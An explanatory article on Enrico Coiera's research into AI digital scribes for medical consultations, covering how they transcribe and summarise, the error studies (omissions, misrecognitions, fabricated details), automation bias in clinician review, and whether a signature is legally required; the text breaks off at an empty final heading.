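# Enrico Coiera on digital scribes and conversational AI in the medical consultation

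## What a digital scribe is and how it turns speech into a note

A digital scribe is software that helps a clinician document a medical consultation. The term covers simple dictation aids as well as systems that record the conversation between doctor and patient and write the whole note. AI scribes, which are now on sale, record the conversation and draft a note, which the clinician then reviews.

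Enrico Coiera, a physician with a PhD in computer science, directs the Centre for Health Informatics at Macquarie University in Sydney and has studied such systems since the mid-2010s. He earlier spent almost a decade at Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories in Britain, where, according to Macquarie University's *Macquarie healthcare pioneer honoured for international leadership in AI and health informatics* (2025), he looked for ways to add AI to patient monitors.

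In *The digital scribe* (2018), Coiera, Kocaballi and colleagues began with a complaint about the electronic health record (EHR), the computer system that holds a patient's notes, results, orders and prescriptions. They said its designers had copied the paper chart onto the screen and put documentation ahead of everything else a doctor does in the room. Record keeping had become the consultation's "primary orchestrator" when it should have been a by-product, and doctors spent longer on documentation and had less time, and worse conversations, with patients. Some clinics, mostly in North America, responded by hiring human scribes to write the record while the doctor attended to the patient. Coiera and his colleagues called this a workaround, and some critics thought it harmful because it took the pressure off EHR makers to improve their products. Coiera's group saw the human scribe more as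 a model for software to copy.

### Three stages

Coiera and colleagues sorted digital scribes by how much of the documentation the computer does, and expected the technology to pass through three stages.

In *human-led* documentation, the clinician still creates the note and software helps. For example, a radiologist dictates a report and speech recognition software transcribes it word for word. Templates, stock paragraphs and programs that check the text for clinical errors are also in this category. This was the state of the art in 2018.

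In *mixed-initiative* documentation, the clinician and the computer share the work. The computer summarises the conversation for the record, and the clinician guides it with a voice command, a gesture or a set phrase that marks which part of the consultation they have reached.

In *computer-led* documentation, the computer runs the whole process and requests help only for exceptions, such as a missing detail or a contradiction. Coiera and his colleagues gave the example of a routine visit to monitor a chronic illness or check recovery from an operation, where everyone knows roughly what will happen. They thought this stage would need major advances in AI.

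They also described an "intelligent clinical environment", in which the room becomes the computer. Microphones identify who is speaking and where, cameras capture the physical examination, and a digital otoscope sends its picture of the ear to software that interprets it and files the result. A program could privately prompt the doctor to ask another question while the patient is still there. Timing mattered to them because a suggested test is of little use once the doctor has finished the assessment and ordered other tests.

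Today's AI scribes don't fit neatly on this scale. They look computer-led because the software does so much of the writing. *AI Scribes* (Coiera and Fraile-Navarro, 2026) cites a comparison in which commercial products produced notes of reasonable quality about a minute after a 15-minute consultation. But a clinician has to review and sign every note, even when nothing unusual happened, so the scribes are far from an autopilot. They don't match the second stage either, in which the clinician and the computer trade the initiative during the visit, because the computer drafts alone and the clinician reviews the draft at the end. The 2018 scale assumed that people would check less as software wrote more, which hasn't happened so far.

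The 2018 paper partly anticipated this. It concluded that a clinician would always need to sign off a digital scribe's document, because Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the paper's third stage. The legal argument is also a bit loose, since a clinical note is not obviously a "decision".

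### Transcribing and summarising

The big technical step in the framework is from transcription to summarisation. Transcription software writes down every word, while a summariser has to select and restate what matters. Coiera and colleagues compared a transcriber to a gene sequencer, which reads out the whole string of DNA without adding or dropping anything. In their analogy, a summariser has to separate the coding sequences from the junk and then explain what the genes do.

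Dictation needs only transcription because the doctor has summarised the consultation before speaking. A digital scribe works from the conversation itself, so it must also summarise.

Summarisation methods fall into two families. *Extractive* methods copy important phrases from the text unchanged, while *abstractive* methods rewrite them in shorter form, based on an inference about what they mean. If a patient says "I get puffed just going up to the bedroom", an extractive summary keeps the sentence. An abstractive one might read "breathless on one flight of stairs", which is closer to how doctors write but would be wrong if the bedroom is more than one flight up.

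### The pipeline

A year later, the Sydney group's *Challenges of developing a digital scribe to reduce clinical documentation burden* (Quiroz, Laranjo and colleagues, including Coiera, 2019) described the engineering of a digital scribe as a chain of modules, each working on the output of the one before.

A digital scribe first records the audio of the consultation. Consulting rooms are noisy, and a doctor who gets up to examine a patient's back no longer faces the microphone. Any loss of audio quality affects every later step.

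Speech recognition then produces a transcript and identifies who said what. Software built for dictation performs poorly on spontaneous talk, which is full of false starts ("I'll get, let me print this for you"), interruptions and people speaking at once. Commercial products of the time had a word error rate (words substituted, omitted or inserted, divided by the number spoken) of 35% or more, even in simulated consultations under near-ideal conditions.

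Next, a module labels each stretch of talk by topic, which narrows what the software has to look for. In a passage about allergies, it needs to find a substance and a bodily reaction. It can skip a passage where the doctor is explaining a condition to the patient, however many medical terms the passage contains.

The scribe then identifies the **medical concepts**. Programs such as MetaMap match words to entries in the Unified Medical Language System, a very large catalogue of medical terms. On its default settings, MetaMap handled the sentence "I am feeling fine" badly, matching "I" to a blood group antibody, "feeling" to emotions, and "fine" to either a qualitative concept or a court fine. Developers can write rules to filter out such matches, but this takes a lot of trial and error. These errors arise because the catalogue's makers designed it for written text, whereas patients speak,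 mostly in lay terms.

The last module writes the summary. The obvious approach was to train it on thousands of transcripts, each paired with an exemplary note. But only people with medical expertise can write these notes, and clinicians differ a good deal in what they include and how they arrange it. The conversations were also scarce because of privacy rules and because the companies that had them didn't share them. One team built its own collection of 3,000 conversations and had medical scribes annotate them.

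Most researchers worked on one step of this process at a time. *The digital scribe in clinical practice* (van Buchem, Boosman and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 20 studies, eleven of which skipped speech recognition and used transcripts that people had typed. This makes the later steps look better than they would with transcripts produced by software. In one of the studies, a summariser scored 0.58 for overlap with a human-written summary when people picked out the noteworthy remarks for it, and 0.42 when software did.

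### Why consultations resist

Medical schools teach the consultation as an orderly sequence of history, examination, diagnosis and treatment. In *A network model of activities in primary care consultations* (2019), Kocaballi, Coiera and colleagues compared this sequence with recordings of 31 consultations with four general practitioners (GPs) at one Australian clinic. They labelled every stretch of talk as one of 15 activities, such as drug history or physical examination, and traced the moves between them.

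In 27 of the 31 consultations, the activities came in fragments and out of order. The average visit contained about twelve episodes, and doctor and patient discussed the present complaint on roughly two separate occasions. In one case of acid reflux, talk about the complaint led to a physical examination, which led to more questions about the complaint, and so on for several rounds. A patient's passing remark about an old medicine could prompt a drug history. So a digital scribe has to gather what was said about each topic from across the conversation and merge it. A phrase like "let me have a listen to your chest" often marked a change of activity, but sometimes the researchers could only infer the change from the next few sentences. The study covered only four doctors in one clinic, and the researchers expected the disorder to generalize to other clinics better than the particular phrases.

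Most of what people say in the room is also irrelevant to the note. Coiera and Liu (2022), in *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, say that less than 20% of it reaches the record. The figure comes from Quiroz, Laranjo and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying relevant information in medical conversations to summarize a clinician-patient encounter*, who had two medically qualified researchers read transcripts of 44 GP consultations and highlight the words they would need for a summary. The maximum was just under 20%, and the average was 9.1%, or about 200 words out of 2,200. The researchers also left nearly three quarters of the medical terms unmarked, so searching for medical keywords would not have found the right passages. Both marked only a small share of the words, though they agreed only moderately on which remarks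 to mark.

Highlighting can only pick out what somebody said, but a good note also includes what the doctor saw and felt during the examination, and conclusions the doctor may never have voiced. Quiroz and colleagues considered having doctors say their observations aloud, but noted that a doctor may not want the patient to hear all of them.

One way around several of these problems was to change how the doctor talks. *A patient-centered digital scribe for automatic medical documentation* (Wang, Lavender and colleagues, 2021) describes a system built at the University of Rochester that responds to cue words. The software starts copying when the doctor says "recap" and stops at "is that right". It then changes "you" to "he" or "she" and files the text in the note. If the doctor mentions "family history", the next recap goes into that section. During the examination the doctor says the findings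 aloud, and a filter that the team trained on medical notes and film scripts removes the small talk.

Coiera and Liu found the idea technically attractive, but pointed out that it requires clinicians to change their behaviour and learn a new style of interaction. The doctor also still has to do the summarising, now out loud, so the software's job is close to dictation. In a trial with two medical students who took turns playing doctor and patient, the system was 2.7 times as fast as typing for the patient's history. The trial was too small to show how well the cue words would work in a busy clinic.

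### One consultation, start to finish

An invented case shows how the modules work. A man sees his doctor about a dry cough that he has had for "two weeks, um, maybe three". When the doctor asks what medicines he takes, he says "just the blood pressure one, ramipril, since March". They chat about his daughter's wedding. The doctor listens to his chest, hears nothing abnormal, and says "okay, good". As he buttons his shirt, the man mentions that his brother has asthma. The doctor asks about fever, and the man answers "no, I feel fine". The doctor knows that ramipril can cause a cough and says, "It could well be the tablet. We'll swap it for losartan and see you in four weeks."

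A microphone on the desk picks up most of this. Speech recognition separates the two voices and writes out the words, perhaps with "ram April" for the drug. The topic module puts the cough and the fever together, although the examination came between them, files the brother under family history and drops the wedding. The concept module has to link "the blood pressure one" and "the tablet" to the same drug, and to take "no, I feel fine" as meaning no fever. An abstractive summariser might then write:

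> Dry cough for 2–3 weeks. No fever. On ramipril since March. Brother has asthma. Examination: none recorded. Probable ramipril cough. Change to losartan, review in 4 weeks.

The doctor examined the chest and found it clear, but the transcript contains only "okay, good". If the software leaves the finding out, the note lacks a good reason for thinking this is not a chest infection. If it writes "chest clear", it is guessing, even though the guess is correct in this case.

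### What large language models changed

In current products, a large language model, an AI model trained on large amounts of text to generate text, replaces the separate topic, concept and summary modules. The paediatric clinicians in *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe on pediatric provider documentation* (2025) recorded visits on their own smartphones rather than in the intelligent room described in 2018. Speech recognition trained on clinical audio produced the transcript, language models wrote the note from it, and the clinician reviewed and edited the note.

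In 2019, Quiroz and colleagues advised tackling the challenges of building a digital scribe one by one rather than attempting a single holistic solution. General-purpose models have since made that plan outdated. In *Expert evaluation of large language models for clinical dialogue summarization*, Fraile Navarro, Coiera and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT with four smaller summarisers, two of them tuned on clinical dialogues. Clinicians rated ChatGPT's summaries highest of the five, close to those written by people. Yet ChatGPT came last on ROUGE, the word-overlap score that researchers had long used to rank summarisers. The study was exploratory, but it suggests that ROUGE had been measuring the wrong thing.

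Coiera and Liu correctly expected large models to improve summaries a great deal. They also thought that fully machine-generated documentation would probably have to wait for basic advances in machine understanding and reasoning. Vendors went ahead without waiting for those advances, and their products now draft whole notes from ordinary conversation, without cue words.

Digital scribes no longer sort topics in a separate step or rely on the word-by-word matching that turned "fine" into a court penalty, so those two obstacles on the 2019 list have gone. The shortage of training data matters less, because a model that has learned from general text needs far fewer medical examples. Vendors still draw on private stores of clinical recordings, though, and developers still need good reference notes to test against. There is also a new difficulty, because the language model underneath a scribe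 may change over time, as Coiera and Fraile-Navarro point out. A clinic that tested its product last year may now be using a different model.

Noise, distance from the microphone and people talking over each other remain problems for speech recognition. No language model can recover a finding that is not in the recording, so the doctor in the example still has to say "your chest is clear" aloud or type it in afterwards.

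## Errors in voice systems and in machine-written notes

Coiera's group first measured errors in a simpler setting than scribing, where doctors operated the EHR by voice. The team ran the experiment twice, and Hodgson, Magrabi and Coiera (2018) compared the results in *Evaluating the Efficiency and Safety of Speech Recognition*.

In the team's first experiment, published in 2017, 35 emergency clinicians did some routine tasks in a commercial EHR with keyboard and mouse and others with speech recognition. Tasks took 18% longer by voice (165 seconds against 140). Excluding typographical errors such as missing full stops, the clinicians made 138 errors by voice and 32 with the keyboard and mouse. The team recorded problems such as selecting the wrong patient and entering the wrong blood glucose level.

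Because the speech software might have been badly set up, the researchers listed 33 problems from the first round and tried to fix them. They rewrote the spoken commands to work from any screen, moved the EHR to a more reliable network, improved the link between the two programs and switched on the spell checker. Then 35 clinicians, 13 of them from the first round, did the tasks in a second round.

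The repairs cut typographical errors by two thirds but barely reduced the others. Simple tasks now took the same time by voice or keyboard. A complex task, which meant looking up a blood glucose result, adding a diagnosis, placing an order and writing a discharge note, took 224 seconds by voice and 192 by keyboard. Across all tasks, the clinicians made 137 non-typographical errors by voice and 26 by keyboard. The researchers judged that 43 of the voice errors and nine of the keyboard errors could cause major harm.

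Hodgson and his colleagues labelled 98 of the 137 voice errors as integration or system errors, meaning they traced them at least partly to the technology. The label can cover a misheard word, a command that stops halfway or one that opens the wrong chart. The excess of potentially major errors with voice came entirely from the simple tasks, which produced 35 by voice and one by keyboard, while the complex tasks produced eight with each method. This suggests a problem with particular steps more than a general danger in speaking to a computer. They thought speech might suit longer blocks of text better than navigation and picking items from menus.

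The fivefold difference in errors shouldn't be used as evidence against AI scribes. A doctor using a scribe talks to the patient and doesn't control the record system by voice, so the failed commands and the time lost to them don't apply. They would matter again if vendors let doctors place orders by voice. Speech recognition can still put a wrong word into a medical record, though, and better integration doesn't necessarily prevent the errors that matter.

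### Voice assistants and health questions

The group also studied conversational agents, systems that converse with people in ordinary language by speech or text. Its systematic review, *Conversational agents in healthcare* (2018), found only 17 articles on 14 agents. Just one randomised trial had tested whether an agent improved health, and it showed a modest reduction in symptoms of depression. Researchers had rarely evaluated patient safety.

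In June 2018, Kocaballi, Quiroz and colleagues put 30 prompts to eight voice assistants, including versions of Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant, and reported the results in *Responses of Conversational Agents to Health and Lifestyle Prompts* (2020). They counted a response to a safety-critical prompt, such as "I am having a heart attack", as appropriate only if it referred the user to a health professional or service. The assistants responded appropriately to safety-critical prompts 41% of the time and to lifestyle prompts, which required only relevant advice, 39% of the time. The wording of a prompt also mattered. Seven of the eight assistants responded appropriately to "I was raped", but only four did to "Someone raped me". In response to "I eat a lot of fast food", Siri gave directions to the nearest place selling it.

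The 2018 assistants gave prewritten answers or passed on web search results, whereas a chatbot built on a large language model composes its reply. The old percentages therefore don't show how well today's chatbots perform.

### Mishearing, omission and fabrication

An AI scribe can make errors that dictation software can't, because it also selects what to record and rewords it. In the earlier example of the man with the ramipril cough, the doctor says "We'll swap it for losartan".

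A *misrecognition* happens if the speech recogniser writes "loratadine", an allergy tablet, instead of "losartan", and the language model copies it into the plan. An *omission* happens if the note records the instruction to start losartan but not the one to stop ramipril, and the next prescriber may then leave both on the list. A *fabrication*, which many researchers call a hallucination, happens if the note adds "50 mg once daily" when the doctor never gave a dose. The error doesn't look wrong because that is a common starting dose for losartan.

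Comparing the note with the transcript would expose the omission and the fabrication, but not the misrecognition, because the transcript contains the same wrong drug. Somebody can catch that error only by replaying the audio or remembering what the doctor said.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, found real examples of such errors when they ran the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. One product changed Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, to cetirizine, an antihistamine taken by mouth. In another consultation, the doctor told the patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but a second product wrote "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the maximum dose. This error is both an omission and a false statement, because the software left out the word "two" and so recorded the wrong dose.

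In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, but the note listed a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

Fox and colleagues also found that the products often filled gaps in the recording with specific details instead of marking them as unknown. Two of the three products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one of these consultations, the doctor said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, and the note still had an examination section describing the rash.

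### How often it happens

Coiera's group studied the question by testing language models alone. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had clinicians compare summaries by ChatGPT and four smaller models with summaries written by a clinician. The clinicians preferred ChatGPT's summaries to those of the smaller models. ChatGPT scored 0.96 for fluency, 0.908 for consistency and 0.862 for overall clinical use, but only 0.573 for coherence. Statistical tests distinguished the ChatGPT and human summaries from those of the other four models.

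That was a good result for a general-purpose model with no special medical tuning. But these scores measure quality, and the average can be high even when one summary names the wrong drug. To find such mistakes, researchers have to go through the notes and count errors, which several teams have now done with commercial scribes.

Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, played recordings of four standardised primary care visits to six products. They noted whether various kinds of error occurred at all, including omissions, wrong numbers, wrong medication names and text in the wrong section. They found no errors in medication names or numbers. All six products omitted information, most often details of the present illness, social history or lifestyle. Three replaced specific terms with vaguer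 ones, and in one instance "Colles fracture" (a break at the wrist) became "dog fracture". The team rated every product's notes good or excellent but did not grade the potential harm of errors. Some omissions had little effect on a product's rating because the missing detail might have been elsewhere in the patient's chart.

For *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) turned 11 real outpatient visits into scripts, which medical residents and researchers read aloud to two AI scribes. The residents found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 draft notes. Omissions made up 83% of the errors for one product and 54% for the other. The researchers also counted text that was true but irrelevant or misplaced, which made up a quarter of the second product's errors. They didn't grade severity, so a missing "left" or "right" in an ear examination counts the same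 as too much detail about steroid injections.

The best evidence on severity comes from Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), who ran eight acted consultations through seven products in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*. They defined an omission as a clinical detail that came up in the consultation but not in the summary, a hallucination as information with no basis in the audio, and a factual inaccuracy as information that contradicted the audio, such as one week of symptoms instead of one year. Four doctors then rated each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal).

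Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors, but the doctors rated only 5.3% of them as serious (an average rating of 4 or more), compared with 18.8% of hallucinations and 17.6% of factual inaccuracies. One hallucination described a non-smoker as a pipe smoker. Omissions were so common that they still accounted for 60% of the serious errors, so a product that never hallucinated would have avoided less than half of them.

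These omission counts need careful interpretation because Draper and colleagues compared summaries with the full transcript, and a good note leaves out most of what people say. Reviewers also disagree about which missing details matter. Fox and colleagues, who used a much stricter test, classed only 23% of their confirmed errors as omissions.

Their study also shows how much the measured error rate depends on the standard used to judge errors. One AI model proposed possible errors in 565 notes. That model and a second one from a different developer then reviewed each possible error, with instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so, and a third model settled disagreements. At least one error remained in 31.3% of the notes. For a fifth of the notes, the researchers had one of the same models judge the same list of possible errors by the standard of an informal read before signing.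 The share of those notes with an error rose from 28% to 97%.

A headline such as "one note in three" therefore means little unless readers know what standard was used. The strict figure seems to reflect real mistakes, since two clinicians who checked separate samples upheld 32 of 33. They also judged all 13 rejected errors they saw to be genuine, which suggests the strict count is too low. However, the products had no access to a patient record, which in a real clinic might have supplied the patient's name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%.

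All these consultations were recorded or staged for testing or teaching. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead analysed comments about real visits that doctors in a large US hospital system had typed into their scribe's app. They therefore captured only the errors that doctors chose to report, and they did not grade the harm. Doctors commented on 467 of 50,123 visits. The researchers excluded 77 comments unrelated to safety. Of the rest, 18.5% concerned medication, including misspelled drugs, wrong doses and poor instructions for tapering a drug.

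This does not mean that the error rate was under 1%, because 415 of the 470 doctors never commented, and a doctor can correct a note without telling anyone. One user sent in 151 comments. Dai and colleagues call their findings signals that safety problems exist in real use, and the data support little more than that. The data do confirm that medication errors happen outside the laboratory, which no one would have expected from Ha and colleagues' four recordings.

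### Why word error rate is a poor guide

Vendors and researchers have long judged speech recognition by its word error rate. This measure gives every word the same weight, so dropping "um" counts as much as dropping "not".

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, tested what this means for a scribe. They took 272 simulated consultations, added background noise to copies of the recordings and ran every version through the same speech recogniser and language model, so any difference in the output had to come from the noise. A second language model compared each output with a physician-checked list of facts, and the team classed an output as unsafe if it contained at least one major error that could plausibly increase the patient's risk.

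Mild, steady noise like that in an office or cafeteria raised the word error rate by 0.71 percentage points, or about seven extra errors per thousand words. The rate of unsafe outputs nearly doubled from 13.6%.

In the transcripts, errors of a word or two changed the clinical meaning. One patient said "I don't see that larger circular rash", but the recogniser dropped the "don't", so the transcript recorded a possible sign of Lyme disease that the patient had denied. Another patient could climb three or four flights of stairs before getting breathless, which became three or four steps in the transcript. In a third transcript, two hours of intense pain became two days, which might make an emergency look less urgent. Each error leaves a well-formed sentence, so the wording gives the language model no sign of a mistake.

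Background speech was much more harmful. About two thirds of the outputs were unsafe even at the lowest noise level, and one transcript included the sentence "I take Metformin", though the patient with the sore ankle had not mentioned this diabetes drug.

Jiang and colleagues built their own pipeline, so these rates don't apply to any product on sale, and an AI model did the grading. Ha and colleagues found that all six commercial scribes they tested handled typing and office sounds excellently, though one included part of an interruption in the note. But they rated overall performance on a three-point scale, and a single missing "don't" could easily leave that score unchanged.

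Even a perfect transcript would not guarantee an accurate note. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the 13.6% of unsafe outputs came from clean recordings. Ha and colleagues gave one product the top mark for its transcripts but not for its notes, and two others the top mark for notes but not for transcripts. A language model can use context to repair a garbled sentence, but it can also omit an allergy that was transcribed correctly.

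### Compared with what?

Coiera and Fraile-Navarro ask whether a digital scribe's errors are equivalent to human errors or have "different risk profiles". They write that a person might briefly lose attention, while a digital scribe doesn't tire but may misrecognise a word or confidently add a medicine that nobody mentioned.

The difference is not absolute, because doctors' notes also contain things that nobody said. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), a study by the scribe vendor Suki, compared AI notes with physicians' own notes for the same visits. Raters found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians'. Some of the physicians' supposed hallucinations may have been things they knew from an earlier visit, and Suki has an interest in the result. Still, quoting only a scribe's fabrication rate wrongly implies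 that physicians' notes contain no fabrications.

The aspirin allergy looks like an error more specific to machines. A doctor who didn't catch the patient's answer could ask again, but the scribe couldn't and wrote down an answer anyway.

Human clinicians have so far written better notes overall than AI scribes. UW Medicine (2026) announced that researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration had given recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians. According to the medical news and reference service epocrates, the human notes scored higher in all five cases. The widest gap was in a case of back pain with background noise, where the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, which fits what Jiang and colleagues found. The recordings were demanding. According to NEJM Clinician, two visits had accented speech, and in one both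 patient and clinician wore masks. The reliability of the scoring scale is also doubtful. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study of 220 emergency department notes in which two raters' scores on the original version of the scale hardly correlated. Small differences in score are therefore meaningless, but a gap of 23 points would be hard to explain by unreliable scoring.

However, the human note-takers in that study worked from a recording, with no patient to look after. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro point out that burnout and cognitive overload already cause errors, which scribes may help to reduce, and that a full safety evaluation must weigh those errors against any new errors the scribes introduce. Machine-written notes should therefore be compared with the notes tired clinicians write during or after a full day of patients, but none of these studies did this. Clinicians' notes probably contain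 errors too, since in the Sydney group's second experiment, 35 clinicians with a keyboard, a short list of tasks and no interruptions still made 26 errors, nine of which could have caused major harm.

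## Checking the note and thinking through it

Hospitals and vendors rely mainly on one safeguard against such errors: a clinician reads every draft and signs it. In 2018 Coiera and colleagues doubted that this would be enough. They warned of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. They also expected scribes to tempt doctors into keeping more detailed records, which take longer to review. Spelled out, the argument runs:

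1. Scribes make errors, and some of them are serious.
2. The record is safe only if the clinician finds those errors before signing.
3. People check a machine less carefully when it is usually right.
4. Longer drafts take more time to check.
5. So either errors enter the record, or the clinician checks everything and loses the time the scribe saved.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 doctors rated 356 AI-drafted notes from their own visits. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the doctor thought could seriously harm the patient if nobody corrected it. One included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. The doctors were volunteers who judged the drafts from memory, so they may have overlooked some omissions.

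### Do clinicians check less?

Coiera's group studied automation bias before AI scribes existed, using software that advises on decisions. Researchers in aviation and similar fields mostly thought that the bias arose only when people did several things at once. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care, and found the bias in single tasks too. These were usually diagnostic tasks in which the machine's answer was hard to verify. A scribe's note is probably hard to verify too, because the doctor has to compare each sentence with a conversation that has already ended.

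Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) measured checking directly in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*. They asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for invented patients, and each list of medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient. The computer's alerts were correct, wrong or switched off. The students could look up any medicine in a built-in reference, and the researchers had told them the alerts might be wrong.

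Students who used the reference spent 34% of their time in it when there were no alerts, 26.6% when the alerts were wrong and 18.2% when they were correct. Compared with students who had no alerts, fewer students with wrong alerts looked up the dangerous medicine, and they made more errors. With wrong alerts, 46% of students missed the danger even after opening the page that explained it, as did 35% of students without alerts. A log showing that a doctor opened a draft before signing would therefore be weak evidence of how well the doctor read it.

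*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), the first report on the experiment, found that harder tasks and interruptions made no difference to the bias. In a later analysis, the students who missed dangerous medicines had a lower mental workload than the others, which doesn't fit well with Lyell and Coiera's suggestion that reducing the load might reduce the bias. When the software's alerts were correct, they greatly reduced prescribing errors.

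Better evidence that trust reduces vigilance comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

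But a radiologist wants a second opinion on an ambiguous image, whereas a doctor checking a scribe's note was present at the visit. Replies to patients' messages are a closer comparison because the doctor edits a machine's draft. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes a simulation by Biro's team in which 20 primary care physicians received 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, the physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of them considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

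Clinicians clearly do some checking when they use real scribes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026) examined the notes from 200 encounters and found that edits most often concerned clinical facts such as orders (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%). Only 7.2% concerned style. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 30 clinicians in California why they made such changes. Several complained that the software turned a suspected diagnosis into a definite one. Clinicians seem to correct this fairly often, since *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that their edits added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. Such corrections take careful reading, but studies of edits can only show the errors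 that clinicians caught.

The amount of editing is also a poor measure of how carefully doctors check notes. In the Davis pilot, doctors left 14.9% of notes unedited, but many of those may have needed no changes, since doctors found no fault in 68% of the drafts they rated. Individual doctors changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average, and some of that variation must be a matter of taste.

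The claim that people check reliable machines less is well supported for alerts and image reading, and plausible for scribes. Human review can still help, however. *For the record* (2026), a review article on the technology, reports that it reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

### What checking costs

In 2019 Quiroz and colleagues wrote that clinicians would accept digital scribes only if correcting a summary took less time than writing one. Few studies have measured this. *For the record* reports that editing each draft took an average of 4.5 minutes in simulations, which is not obviously faster than typing a short note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing an AI-drafted reply to a patient may take longer than writing one from scratch.

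The evidence on length is mixed, and whether a scribe lengthens the record depends on who would otherwise have written it. One of Guo and colleagues' clinicians called the drafts "too wordy and paragraphy", and many trimmed them. But *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe on Medical Student Objective Structured Clinical Examination Notes* (Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Yale in which 37 of 47 first-year medical students thought the AI's note was more concise than their own.

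Doubts about a note also take up doctors' time. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, observed or interviewed 17 family doctors in the Toronto area. One described finding a statement in a note and not knowing whether the patient had said it or the scribe had made it up. Another had trouble remembering, between patients, which corrections were still needed.

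An invented example shows how accuracy and checking time interact. A doctor writes 20 notes a day, five days a week, and needs five minutes for each without a scribe. With a scribe, the number of serious errors left in a week's signed notes is the number of notes, times the serious errors per draft, times the share of those errors the doctor misses.

| Serious errors in drafts | Checking time per note | Share caught | Serious errors signed per week | Time saved per day |
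|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 notes | 1 minute | 50% | 2.5 | 80 minutes |
| 1 in 20 notes | 4.5 minutes | 90% | 0.5 | 10 minutes |
| 1 in 100 notes | 1 minute | 50% | 0.5 | 80 minutes |
| 1 in 100 notes | none | 0% | 1 | 100 minutes |

The first two rows show the dilemma in the 2018 argument, where the doctor can either save time or have a safer record. The dilemma weakens as the drafts improve. With the more accurate scribe, a quick check leaves as few errors as a thorough check did before, and even a doctor who stops reading the notes signs off on fewer errors than the hurried doctor in the first row. Complacency can offset part of the gain from a better scribe, but it would have to be extreme to offset all of it.

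The error rate in the first two rows is close to the Davis figure, but the shares of errors caught are made up. Taylor and colleagues didn't count the errors that remained after signing, and without that count a clinic can't tell which row applies to it.

Fox and colleagues found that failures clustered in allergies, medication, invented patient identities and physical examinations written up after telephone calls, so a doctor with only a minute to check a note should look there first. Software can also help. They cite an AI checker with access to the patient's record that agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in generated hospital summaries. But such a checker tests what the note contains, and their companion paper describes "omission blindness" in AI judges. People also miss omissions, because nothing on the page draws attention to a missing symptom.

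### Does anyone have to sign?

Coiera and colleagues argued from Article 22 that a clinician would always have to sign the note, but they quoted only part of the sentence. The right to refuse purely automated decisions covers only those that have legal effects for a person or affect the person in a similarly significant way. A note that records a cough and a clear chest is not such a decision, and if a doctor reads it and then chooses a treatment, the doctor has made the decision. The article would matter more if software acted on an unsigned note, for instance if an insurer's program used it to refuse a claim.

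Article 22 also has exceptions. One is the person's explicit consent, though someone who consents can still ask for a human to intervene. In the 2018 paper, consent was something patients might have to give *in addition* to the clinician's signature. Article 22 therefore doesn't support the word "always", although other laws or professional rules may still require a signature.

Kocaballi, Ijaz and colleagues (2020), including Coiera, held three workshops in which 16 GPs discussed the problems of their consultations and imagined an AI documentation assistant. The researchers concluded that a human would have to supervise such assistants until there was strong evidence that they could work reliably alone. This was a better argument for supervision than the group's previous one because it made the requirement depend on evidence, so it could one day lapse.

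Three themes came out of the workshops: professional autonomy, collaboration between people and AI, and new models of care. The GPs worried about the legal consequences of constant recording and about other people having access to complete records of their consultations. They expected conversation and empathy to remain the doctor's core tasks whatever the software did. They also questioned why AI projects concentrated on efficiency rather than patient care, a question Coiera himself would ask in 2026. The workshops involved only sixteen doctors imagining a future product, so they don't show how people behave with a real one.

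### Writing as part of thinking

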